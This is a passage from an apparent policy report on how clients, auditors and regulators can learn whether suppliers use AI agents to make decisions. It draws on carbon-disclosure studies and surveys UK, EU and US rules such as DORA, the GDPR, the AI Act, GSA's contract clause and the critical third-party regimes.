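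Shadow banks also differ from outsourcers because they mostly compete with banks instead of working for them. A limit on large insurers' use of AI agents could similarly send customers to small, exempt insurers that use agents freely. The delegation to AI would then happen outside large organisations, so an auditor who followed all of a large insurer's contracts still wouldn't find it.

A study of carbon emissions is closer to outsourcing. Since 2013 the United Kingdom has required listed companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but the 2013 rule did not cover their suppliers' emissions. Deng, Hung and Wang (2024), in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, compared 321 British companies with 522 from other European countries between 2008 and 2018. After the rule, British companies' reported emissions fell relative to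 the others'. Their suppliers' estimated emissions rose by 4.3%, and the total hardly changed.

A typical British company in the sample had direct emissions of about 24,000 tonnes a year and supplier emissions of about 157,000. A 4.3% increase in supplier emissions is therefore roughly 6,800 tonnes, or 28% of the direct emissions that the company had to report.

Fewer than 6% of the companies disclosed their suppliers' emissions, so the researchers relied mostly on a data company's estimates, which may be crude. They therefore also looked at the suppliers' own direct emissions. These rose at the British companies' foreign suppliers but fell at their British suppliers, which were also under the rule. The comparison companies' foreign suppliers showed no such rise. This pattern is hard to explain by cost alone. The shift to suppliers was also greater among British companies that had higher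 direct emissions before the rule and so faced more pressure to cut them.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. Deng and colleagues report that Jouvenot and Krueger, who studied the same British rule using a narrower sample and different data, found no change in suppliers' emissions. *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* finds that mandatory disclosure reduces emissions in the supply chain as well as at the company, which suggests real improvement. In *Outsourcing Climate Change*, Dai, Duan and Liang find widespread outsourcing of emissions to foreign suppliers, but conclude that avoiding regulation doesn't fully explain it and that managers whose interests differ from shareholders' play a large role. So the British study is decent evidence that some firms moved emissions because of the rule, but not that firms generally respond to disclosure rules this way.

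If firms outsource work when a rule leaves out suppliers, they might bring it back in-house when a rule covers them. Carter, Lee and Yu (2025) tested this in *Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures*, using a proposal by the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In March 2021 the commission asked for comments on climate reporting and hinted that companies might have to report their suppliers' emissions. Its later proposal would have exempted smaller companies from this requirement.

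Using customs records for 2,189 companies, the researchers found that affected companies cut their imports relative to exempt ones. The cuts were concentrated among companies for which reporting suppliers' emissions would probably be costlier, such as those that hadn't reported any emissions before. The researchers found no sign of a fall in imports from the companies' own foreign subsidiaries, whose emissions would have counted as the companies' own anyway. The pandemic and new tariffs also disrupted trade in these years, but they should have affected subsidiaries' shipments too. Affected companies also talked more about in-house production when presenting their results to investors.

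The commission dropped the requirement on suppliers' emissions from its final rule in March 2024, so companies had changed their supply chains in response to a duty that never took effect. Researchers studying a new AI rule would need figures from before the first public hint of it, because companies could make most of their changes before the rule came into force.

Buyers may also influence suppliers just by asking for information. *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures along Supply Chains* (Deng, 2025) found that suppliers' direct emissions fell after their customers joined a programme that requests emissions data. The effect was greater when the customers had more bargaining power, so it may be weak for a small insurer that depends on a large AI company.

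### What carries over to AI

None of these studies tests whether an AI rule has pushed AI work to suppliers. A general rise in AI bought from suppliers, like the one in the British regulators' survey, doesn't show that one has, because firms may have bought more as vendors' products improved. Without a comparison between firms that a rule covers and firms that it doesn't, the increase is consistent with any of the three motives.

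The studies can still help predict what might happen, as long as we keep in mind how AI agents differ from factories. One difference is speed. A company that moves production abroad has to find a factory, ship materials and train workers. Our insurer already has an outsourcer with agents, and could send it another 100,000 claims by changing a setting, if the contract allowed it. In the emissions study, the increase was larger at foreign suppliers with longer and stronger ties to the British companies. An auditor looking for avoidance should therefore start with a client's existing suppliers, not only its new contracts.

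An insurer can also take claims back from an outsourcer as quickly as it sends them out. Suppose a rule limits how many claims the insurer's own agents may decide, and the regulator checks the figure every December. The insurer could send its simple claims to the outsourcer in late November and take them back in January. Moving work back and forth like this would be very expensive for a factory owner, but it might not be for the insurer. The regulator could prevent it by counting decisions over the whole year.

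AI agents also leave better records than physical goods. A smelter mixes ore from many mines, so nobody can tell by looking at the metal where it came from. An agent's decision can carry the claim's reference number and a timestamp through every company in the chain. Complexity is therefore a less convincing excuse for AI than for minerals. But the clothing middleman shows that information can exist without anyone collecting it, and in our insurer's chain the vendor holds the most useful logs and may delete them.

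The insurer could adapt the middleman's prediction method. It would first need to find out who or what decided a sample of claims, perhaps from the vendor's logs. It could then test how well the price, the time taken and the outsourcer's past behaviour predicted whether an agent had made the decision, and check the claims that looked most likely to have been decided by one. The method would work best on careless suppliers, since a supplier that was hiding its agents could delay their decisions to make them look human.

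A client that moves agents to a supplier also gives up some control over quality. Suppose a rule adds £2 to the cost of each decision by the insurer's own agents. The insurer could save £160,000 a year by moving its 80,000 agent decisions to the outsourcer. If each wrong decision costs it £200, an error rate one percentage point higher at the outsourcer would cancel the saving (80,000 × 1% × £200). An insurer that trusted its own agents more than the outsourcer's would have good reason to keep them and comply with the rule.

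However, this restraint depends on who pays for the errors. An insurer loses money by wrongly paying a claim but saves money by wrongly refusing one, unless the customer complains. The manager who outsources the work may also have changed jobs by the time the complaints arrive. Similarly, Dai and colleagues found that outsourcing emissions raised short-term profits but reduced the firms' value. Poor quality is therefore an unreliable deterrent, particularly for decisions where errors hurt customers more than the insurer.

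The client might not escape liability either. If the law holds the insurer responsible for a decision whoever makes it, moving the agents to a supplier saves it only the cost of any duties that apply to its own systems. Outsourcing might still make a breach harder to discover, so a client that cares mainly about being caught could gain from it even when its legal responsibility stays the same. In the inequality above, the law sets the penalty, *P*, but the supplier chain can lower the chance of discovery, *d*. Reducing *d* from 10% to 5% has the same effect on the client's calculation as halving *P*.

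A researcher could test for rule avoidance without knowing how many AI agents the outsourcers use. Suppose a new rule limits agents at insurers with more than 1,000 employees. She could compare the share of claims outsourced by insurers just above and just below that size, starting well before the government first mentions the rule. If the larger insurers began to outsource more, and the rise was greatest among those whose own agents had decided the most claims, avoidance would be the most likely explanation. It would be even more likely if they mainly outsourced the simple claims their agents used to decide and kept the difficult ones for their own staff. Insurers must already know which claims they send out, so the figures should exist, but a regulator would probably have to order the companies to hand them over.

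## What must a client know about its suppliers by law?

A client that moves AI agents to a supplier usually remains legally responsible for what the agents do. Financial regulators established this principle long before AI agents existed. Under the FCA's Handbook, a bank or investment firm that outsources an important function remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has an equivalent rule for insurers. If the outsourcer wrongly refuses a claim, our invented insurer has to correct the mistake and can't just send the policyholder to the outsourcer.

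In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the regulator will not let firms outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the publication covers AI tools that a firm develops, that a third party supplies, that are embedded in another system, or that staff use to support decisions. The outsourcer's agents don't fit these categories well, because the outsourcer supplies decided claims, not an AI tool. The FCA would very likely still hold the insurer responsible for those claims, but an insurer that worked through the four categories could leave the agents out.

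The publication creates no new rules. Its examples of good practice include keeping an inventory of AI agents and knowing about significant changes to suppliers' models. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA also found some firms had no formal process for testing and approving AI uses, which left gaps in their documentation. Those firms were fully responsible for their AI despite the gaps.

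The American approach is similar, but it is guidance and not binding. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking regulators issue joint guidance on third-party risk management* (2023) reports that in June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the OCC replaced their separate guidance on third parties with a joint version. Under this version, hiring a third party does not reduce a bank's duty to operate safely and obey the law.

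The agencies' main revision in 2026 was to their related guidance on model risk. The new version, dated 17 April in FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), discusses vendors' models, but ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. It also explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. So if a supplier replaces an ordinary scoring model with an AI agent, the model guidance stops applying even though the supplier is delegating more to software. The 2023 guidance on third parties still applies, whatever technology the supplier uses.

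The agencies have also deleted "reputation risk" from 15 joint documents, as Cooley's *Agencies Strip Reputation Risk From Interagency Supervisory Guidance* describes. Examiners may now have less basis to object to a supplier's AI merely because it could embarrass the bank, but the deletion doesn't change who is responsible for the supplier's work.

In the United States, the states regulate insurers. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and about half the states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin advises insurers to vet AI systems developed by third parties and to seek audit rights in their contracts with those third parties. Like the FCA's list, it is better suited to software that an insurer acquires than to AI agents that a claims outsourcer runs for itself.

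### Responsible, but without a record

A regulator deciding who is responsible for a wrongly refused insurance claim needs the policy, the claim and the refusal, but doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI agent refused it.

Suppose the outsourcer gets 2% of its 600,000 claims wrong, and each mistake costs the insurer £200 to put right. The insurer then pays £2.4 million for 12,000 mistakes. The agents decide 420,000 of the claims, and people decide the rest. If both are wrong 2% of the time, the agents make 8,400 of the mistakes and people make 3,600. If the agents make 4,200 and people make 7,800, their error rates are 1% and 4.3%. The insurer's compensation accounts would be identical in both cases.

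The other 588,000 claims matter more to an auditor who wants to count delegated decisions. The outsourcer decided them correctly, so they create no liability, and the responsibility rule gives nobody a reason to record who or what decided them.

Responsibility does put some pressure on clients to find out how their suppliers work. In the UK, a senior manager can be personally liable for a breach in her area if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A claims director who had never asked how the outsourcer decides claims would have a weak defence. But a regulator mostly tests that defence after something has gone wrong, so an outsourcer whose agents do good work could go years without anyone asking how it decides claims.

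A client that must know about its suppliers' AI therefore needs a more specific duty than responsibility for the result. European law has several.

### DORA and the register of technology contracts

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025, is meant to keep them running when their technology fails. It repeats the responsibility rule and requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and give the register to its regulator.

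For services that support a critical or important function, the register must include the subcontractors that effectively underpin those services. The official template gives each company a rank, with the direct supplier at 1, its subcontractor at 2, and so on. If our insurer operated in the EU, its entry for the claims software that its own staff use would list the vendor at rank 1 and probably the model provider at rank 2. An auditor could identify a fourth party from the register without asking the vendor.

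It is less clear whether DORA covers the outsourcer. The law applies to digital and data services that a supplier provides through technology systems on an ongoing basis. A company that supplied 200 claims handlers could reasonably argue that it sells insurance work, not technology. If agents then took over most of the claims, that argument would weaken, and the insurer might have to add the outsourcer to the register. But the insurer would first have to learn about the agents, so an auditor hoping to discover them from the register might not find them there.

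Even a complete entry would reveal little about delegation. The template sorts technology services into 19 types, such as software licences, data analysis and several kinds of cloud service, but has no type for AI or automated decisions. A program that stores letters and one that refuses claims could both be listed as "software as a service".

In March 2025, the European Commission adopted separate rules on subcontracting for technology services that support critical or important functions. Before a firm lets a supplier subcontract such a service, it must assess whether the supplier can identify the subcontractors in the chain and tell the firm about them. The contract must also require the supplier to notify the firm of material changes to the subcontracting early enough for the firm to object.

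The EU's three financial supervisory authorities drafted another article that would have made firms monitor the subcontracting chain themselves. The Commission rejected it, saying the law hadn't authorised the supervisors to go that far. A firm therefore depends heavily on its direct supplier to monitor the rest of the chain. It may also not be told when a supplier automates without changing subcontractors, for instance by switching on an agent in the claims program it already uses.

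The same three authorities tested the quality of firms' registers in a voluntary trial in 2024. They ran 116 automated checks on almost 1,000 registers. Only 6.5% passed every check, and half of the rest failed five or more.

These results look worse than they are, since a missing identification code is enough to fail a check. Firms were also practising before the duty took effect, so later registers should be better. But a register that passes every check can still be incomplete, because automated checks can find blank or inconsistent entries but not a subcontractor the supplier never named.

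### Personal data and the list of sub-processors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies further along the supplier chain, and also outside finance. The UK has kept its own version. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. Our insurer is the controller of its policyholders' data, and the outsourcer is normally a processor. The software vendor is a sub-processor if it handles claim files, and so is the model provider if the vendor sends it the contents of those files.

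Under Article 28, the outsourcer needs the insurer's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. The insurer can authorise one named company or give a general authorisation. With a general authorisation, the outsourcer must tell the insurer about each planned addition or replacement and give it a chance to object. The outsourcer must also impose the same data protection duties on the new company, and it remains liable to the insurer if that company fails to meet them. Because the law requires this flow-down clause, the insurer doesn't need bargaining power to get it.

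In October 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, issued an opinion on long chains of processors. It concluded that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk. The controller must also be able to show that these companies offer sufficient guarantees, but it can check less where the risk is lower and does not have to collect every contract in the chain.

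On paper, the opinion removes the accountability horizon for personal data. An insurer that complied with it would know the names of the outsourcer, the software vendor and the model provider. If a well-known AI company appeared among those names in June, a curious auditor would ask what the company was doing with the claims.

She would have to ask whether the model drafts letters or refuses claims, because the list need not show this. Under the Board's earlier guidance, the controller must make the essential decisions about data, such as whose data to use and for how long, but can leave practical ones, such as which software to run, to the processor. An outsourcer could plausibly treat a switch from handlers to agents as a practical decision if the agents use the same data for the same purpose.

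The list may stay the same. If the outsourcer runs an openly available model on its own computers, no new company receives data, so there is nothing to authorise. The same is true if it gets the model from a cloud company that already stores the claim files. The GDPR therefore makes agents that run on an outside company's model easier for an auditor to see than agents the outsourcer hosts itself, although both kinds decide claims.

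Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer to covering delegation itself. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, the controller must tell people that they exist and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. An automated refusal of a large claim for a burned-out house would very probably fall under Article 22, while automated payment of a windscreen claim in full might not.

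To inform its policyholders truthfully, the insurer must know whether the outsourcer's agents decide claims alone. The duty to inform them is one of the few legal duties that depend on who or what made the decision. The insurer can require the outsourcer's help, because a processor must assist the controller in respecting people's rights over their data.

A supplier can't easily escape the rules on automated decisions by leaving the last step to a person. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice draws strongly on it. Suppose the outsourcer's agent scores each claim for fraud, and the insurer's staff refuse every claim with a bad score without reading the file. On the court's reasoning, the agent's score would be the decision, even though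 a person at another company sends the refusal.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but it still requires safeguards for them. A handler who approves a file every 12 seconds would struggle to show meaningful involvement.

An insurer that knows its suppliers automate decisions may still be unable to help an auditor much. It has to tell people that automated decisions exist, but it doesn't have to publish how many there are, or even count them. A privacy notice reading "we and our suppliers may make automated decisions about your claim" wouldn't show whether agents decide 1% of claims or 70%.

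### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI directly and divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. In our insurer's chain, the software vendor would be the provider of the claims agent, and the underlying model's developer would have separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. The outsourcer would be the deployer, because it runs the agent in its own business.

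The insurer may have no role under the Act, since it didn't build the agent and doesn't use it in any ordinary sense. A regulator could argue that the insurer has the system under its authority if it dictates the claims rules and the agent's payment limits, but the Act doesn't specify how to treat a client that buys the agent's work from someone else.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, many of which the Act defines by a list of uses. The list includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Handling claims is not on the list, so an AI agent that rejects a claim for a stolen bicycle is not high-risk, whether the insurer or a supplier runs it.

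These duties are also not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, so the software vendor gets information that the insurer has no right to see.

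The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. A recruitment firm that uses an AI system to rank applicants for a client is the system's deployer. Once the Act applies in full, the firm will have to assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the system on them. The Act doesn't require the firm to tell its client, so an applicant could learn about the AI before the company that is hiring her does.

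High-risk systems have to record events automatically, and these logs would be valuable to an auditor. But a six-month retention period is short for an annual audit. An auditor who arrived in January to examine the previous calendar year might find no logs from before July. The client would also need an audit right in its contract to see the rest.

### The US government's clause on contractors' AI

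Governments can require disclosure in the contracts they award. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the US government, published a draft clause that came close to what an auditor of delegation would want.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a contractor to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system used to perform it. The contractor would also have had to give 30 days' notice before adding an AI "service provider". This term covered any company, even one without a subcontract, that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses an AI system, and the contractor would have been responsible for the provider's compliance. Systems that worked through intermediate steps would have had to summarise those steps, including their decision points, and the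 government would have owned the logs.

If a government agency, instead of our insurer, had hired the same outsourcer to decide benefit claims, then on a broad reading of the March draft it would have learned within a month that the outsourcer used AI agents, and would have had a right to a summary of what they did. It would not have been told how many claims the agents decided, but it could have counted them from the logs.

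But a contract for claims handling might not have contained the clause. Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026) points out that the instructions to officials covered contracts for AI capabilities, while the clause also mentioned AI that a contractor uses to do its work. If officials had followed the instructions literally, they would have left the clause out of the outsourcer's contract, despite its broad wording.

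GSA published a second draft in June that covered only contracts in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents, would process government data. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) describes how the draft's duties would have passed down to the model's developer, the system's operator, the integrator and the service provider. The draft made exceptions for models inside common commercial products and for incidental functions.

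GSA issued the final clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September. It excludes the outsourcer's agents. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It doesn't apply to models in a contractor's "internal business, back-office, operational, or performance-support systems" that the government isn't buying and can't access, even if they incidentally process government data.

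According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies when a supplier delivers AI to an agency, but not when the supplier only uses AI in its own work. An agency that buys an AI agent to decide claims is therefore protected, but it normally isn't if it pays a company to decide the claims with the same agent. The clause would have been little help in a case like Deloitte's in Australia, where the client bought a report and the supplier's own tools generated false references in it.

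The contracting officer, the official in charge of a purchase, can still apply the clause to a contractor's internal tools, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This power is useful for a large contract, but an officer who doesn't suspect that the outsourcer uses agents has no reason to exercise it.

Contractors had decent reasons to want a narrower clause. A large company may use language models in its email, search tools and payroll software, and a full list would be long, soon out of date and mostly irrelevant to the government. FedScoop quotes Bruce Andrews of the chip company Nvidia, who wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is a sensible way to protect data, which is the clause's purpose, but tracking delegation would require obligations tied to decisions. GSA might have kept the list short by asking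 only about systems that make or recommend decisions under the contract.

Where the clause does apply, it gives the client more than most private contracts would:

- Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the contractor has to pass the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model and handle government data, and use its best efforts to vet them.
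- Legal 500 lists 30 days' notice before a model is added or replaced. If a model provider withdraws a model, the contractor has five business days from the provider's notice to tell the government.
- MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes a duty to provide a summary of an agent's recorded steps, along with an audit trail. The clause doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.
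- The clause overrides a contractor's commercial terms that conflict with it.

The March draft counted logs and metadata (data about when and how someone used the system) among the outputs the government would own, but according to Mondaq, the final version excludes them. An agency can look at the audit trail, but may find it harder to keep the underlying logs after the contract ends.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's normal purchasing rules. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts in November. According to FedScoop, the clause serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments. Anyone who wants contractors to disclose the AI they use to do their work could therefore still argue for the March version.

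MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes guidance under which the Department of Defense seeks documentation from companies supplying language models, including subcontractors that help provide them. The guidance concerns truthfulness and political neutrality in AI that the department buys, so it too is poorly suited to a contractor that quietly automates a service.

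Other governments have drafted questions and clauses about contractors' own use of AI. A UK procurement note from 2024 gives central government departments sample questions on whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether it will use AI in the service. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses on contractors that use AI to deliver a service. Both cover the right subject, but they work only if the buyer includes them.

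### Applying the rules to the insurer's chain

The table shows what each regime would do for an insurer whose outsourcer's agents decide 420,000 claims. For the American rules, the hypothetical client is a bank or a government agency instead.

| Regime | When it applies | What the client has to know or can find out | Would it reveal the outsourcer's agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK responsibility rule | A regulated firm outsources important work | Enough to oversee the supplier | Not by itself |
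| US banking agencies' 2023 guidance | A bank uses a third party | What its own vetting uncovers | Only if the bank asks |
| DORA | A financial firm buys a technology service | Its suppliers, and the subcontractors behind critical services | It might name the vendor and model provider, but not what the agents decide |
| GDPR, Article 28 | A supplier handles personal data | Every company that handles the data | Only indirectly, if a new model provider joins the list |
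| GDPR, automated decisions | A computer alone makes a decision with serious effects on a person | Whether such decisions exist | Yes in principle, but not how many there are |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | A listed high-risk use, from December 2027 | Little, if the outsourcer is the deployer | No, because claims are not on the list |
| GSA's final clause | The US government buys a system built around a language model | The system's recorded steps, model changes and some subcontractors | No, unless the contracting officer extends the clause |

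An insurer that combined these duties could learn more than any one of them requires. For example, it might see a new model provider on the GDPR list, ask whether the model decides claims alone so that it can update its privacy notice, and then invoke a right to audit under DORA if the outsourcer counts as a technology supplier. But the insurer doesn't have to combine the answers. In a large insurer, the privacy team, the technology risk team and the claims department may each hold one of them.

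Most of the duties apply only where personal data, a technology service or a listed use is involved. None applies just because a supplier has handed a decision to AI, although the rules on automated decisions come close. The FCA may eventually introduce one that does. According to Mondaq's commentary on the October publication, the regulator plans to develop a "trusted framework" for AI agents in finance, with standards on their identity and the authority that firms delegate to them. If every agent had to have an identity, the insurer could ask the outsourcer to attach it to each claim. The FCA has yet to say whether the standards would be binding or would cover an unregulated outsourcer.

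### Outside finance

A supermarket chain or a telephone company has no equivalent of DORA's register. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in energy, transport, health and some other sectors to manage the security of their direct suppliers, but a supplier's agent can be secure and still make every decision. The GDPR is the main rule that covers all kinds of business. Under it, a telephone company that outsources complaints should know which companies receive its customers' data and whether a computer alone makes significant decisions about those customers.

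Protection is patchier in the United States, which has no general federal law like the GDPR. California has rules on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. Like Article 22, the rules depend on how far a machine has taken over the decision. They apply only to personal information and to listed significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care.

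Clients mostly have no legal duty to know how their suppliers do work that concerns goods or other companies. Suppose a retailer hires an outsourcer to manage its stock, and the outsourcer's agents decide how much to order from 3,000 small manufacturers. A cancelled order could close a factory. If the manufacturer is a sole trader, her records are personal data and the GDPR may give her some rights, but the law doesn't treat a limited company's order history as personal data. The AI Act doesn't list this use as high-risk. The retailer can ask who or what places its orders, but the outsourcer can refuse to answer unless their contract requires it to.

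## Can regulators audit the suppliers themselves?

A supplier can refuse to answer one client's questions about its AI agents, but it would find it much harder to refuse a regulator with legal powers. This suggests a strong reply to the claim that supplier chains prevent effective audits. If many clients share a few large suppliers, outsourcing concentrates decisions that were once spread across many firms, and an inspector may find more of them by visiting the suppliers than the clients.

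Suppose there are 100 insurers like our invented one. Each insurer's own agents decide 80,000 claims a year and its outsourcer's agents decide 420,000, for a total of 50 million across all the insurers. Five outsourcers share the outsourced work equally. An inspector with time for five visits who went to five insurers would find 400,000 agent decisions in their in-house systems, or 0.8% of the total. If she went to the five outsourcers instead, she would find 42 million, or 84%.

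Let *s* again be the share of claims that a client handles itself, and *a* and *b* the shares that the client's and the supplier's agents decide. With *n* clients and *k* suppliers of equal size, a visit to a supplier finds

(*n*/*k*) × (1 − *s*)*b* / (*sa*)

times as many agent decisions as a visit to a client. In this example that is 20 × 5.25, or 105. Inspecting an outsourcer with 20 clients will take longer, but even if it takes 20 times as long, the inspector finds five times as many decisions per day.

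A regulator's examiner can also compare the supplier's clients, for instance to see whether the same agent refuses far more of one insurer's claims than another's. Unlike the accountant who writes the supplier's SOC report, she isn't chosen or paid by the supplier.

Auditing suppliers works only if a small number of them make the decisions. The British survey found high concentration among cloud companies and sellers of AI models, but nobody has shown the same for claims outsourcers. If 525 small outsourcers shared the work of the 100 insurers, a regulator would find no more by visiting one of them than by visiting an insurer. The regulator also needs the power to inspect suppliers, and a reason to ask them about decisions.

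### American bank examiners

US bank regulators have been able to examine some suppliers directly since 1962. Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank pays another company for certain services, the federal agency that supervises the bank may examine the work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Nobody has to designate the supplier first. The bank must notify its supervisor within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first. The agencies jointly examine the most important technology suppliers and choose others to examine according to risk.

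This is close to what an auditor of delegation wants. On a plain reading, an examiner who may ask a bank for the logs of its own loan-refusing agent may also ask a supplier for those logs when the supplier runs the agent for the bank. A supplier could object that the Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical and similar functions, and that refusing a loan isn't one of these. The Act also doesn't cover insurers, so it would apply to our outsourcer only for any work it did for banks.

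The agencies keep their examination reports confidential, though client banks can obtain part of them. In 2013 the journalist Brian Krebs published details of an FDIC report on Fidelity National Information Services (FIS), which processes payments and accounts for banks around the world. Examiners had found more than 10,000 cases of default passwords still in use, and the FDIC sent its findings to FIS's client banks. The weakness mattered to many banks, most of which could hardly have found it themselves. But the finding concerned security, and because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell how often examiners ask who or what makes decisions.

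Legal power doesn't guarantee easy access either. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that when Federal Reserve examiners visited Amazon's cloud business, they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but couldn't take anything away.

### Nine critical third parties in the UK

The British regime is newer and narrower. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party only if the failure or disruption of its services could threaten stability or confidence in the UK financial system. The Treasury generally acts on the regulators' recommendation, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*.

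The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists the suppliers as Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The second group supplies services such as investment software and payments, so the regime can reach well beyond cloud computing.

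The nine companies the UK has designated include four cloud companies, but none whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The four cloud companies sell access to AI models, but the regulators oversee only the services that are systemic for finance, and it is unclear from the Treasury's announcements whether those include the models.

Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank of England in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that an AI provider could qualify if a failure of its services would put financial stability at risk. After the July designations, the committee said the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The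 Critical Third Parties Regime*. Adding a firm would take about six months under the process described in Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, so a designation process that began in December 2026 would run until about June 2027.

HM Treasury (2024) explains that the regulators can set and enforce rules for designated suppliers, gather information from them and investigate them. The suppliers must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. The regulators do not appear to have published findings about any of the nine designated suppliers, but the designations are recent.

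Designation implies no judgement on the quality, security or reliability of a supplier's services, according to a letter from the responsible minister in Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). A client therefore shouldn't treat it as a clean audit report. The Treasury also expects to designate only a small proportion of suppliers, according to JD Supra's *UK HMT Publishes Policy Paper on its Approach to Designation*. Our outsourcer, with 40 clients, is large, but its failure would probably not threaten the financial system.

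### Nineteen designated suppliers in the EU

Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate critical technology suppliers. They consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its clients are, whether the clients use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. Much of the evidence comes from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms submit, so the authorities could easily overlook a supplier that its clients left out.

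The authorities made their first 19 designations in November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services among them. The total was still 19 in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The initial list has no specialist AI developer either, but it includes Tata, Accenture and Capgemini. These companies run business processes for clients as well as supplying technology, so they resemble our outsourcer more than a cloud company does.

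One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier and may demand documents, examine records, interview staff and inspect premises. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion could be fined up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total.

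When the overseer finds a problem, it can recommend changes but not order them. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using it. Regulators would hesitate to do this to a cloud company that thousands of firms depend on.

The overseer's power is also limited outside the EU, where it can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the foreign authorities don't object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the regulators will have over American cloud companies. The overseer can question an EU subsidiary that has been designated, but an American parent company might hold the logs.

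The authorities have published sector-wide findings, but these rest on financial firms' own reports rather than inspections of suppliers. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, about 29% of which began with a failure at a third party. Those roughly 980 incidents are good evidence that suppliers matter for outages, but they don't show how many decisions suppliers have automated. Findings about individual suppliers may take longer, since Mondaq's *Looking Back To Navigate Forward* says that, for parts of DORA, regulators are still writing rules and building capacity.

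### Using outage powers to examine decisions

Both European regimes exist to keep services running. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* describes the UK oversight as limited to the resilience of services suppliers provide to financial firms.

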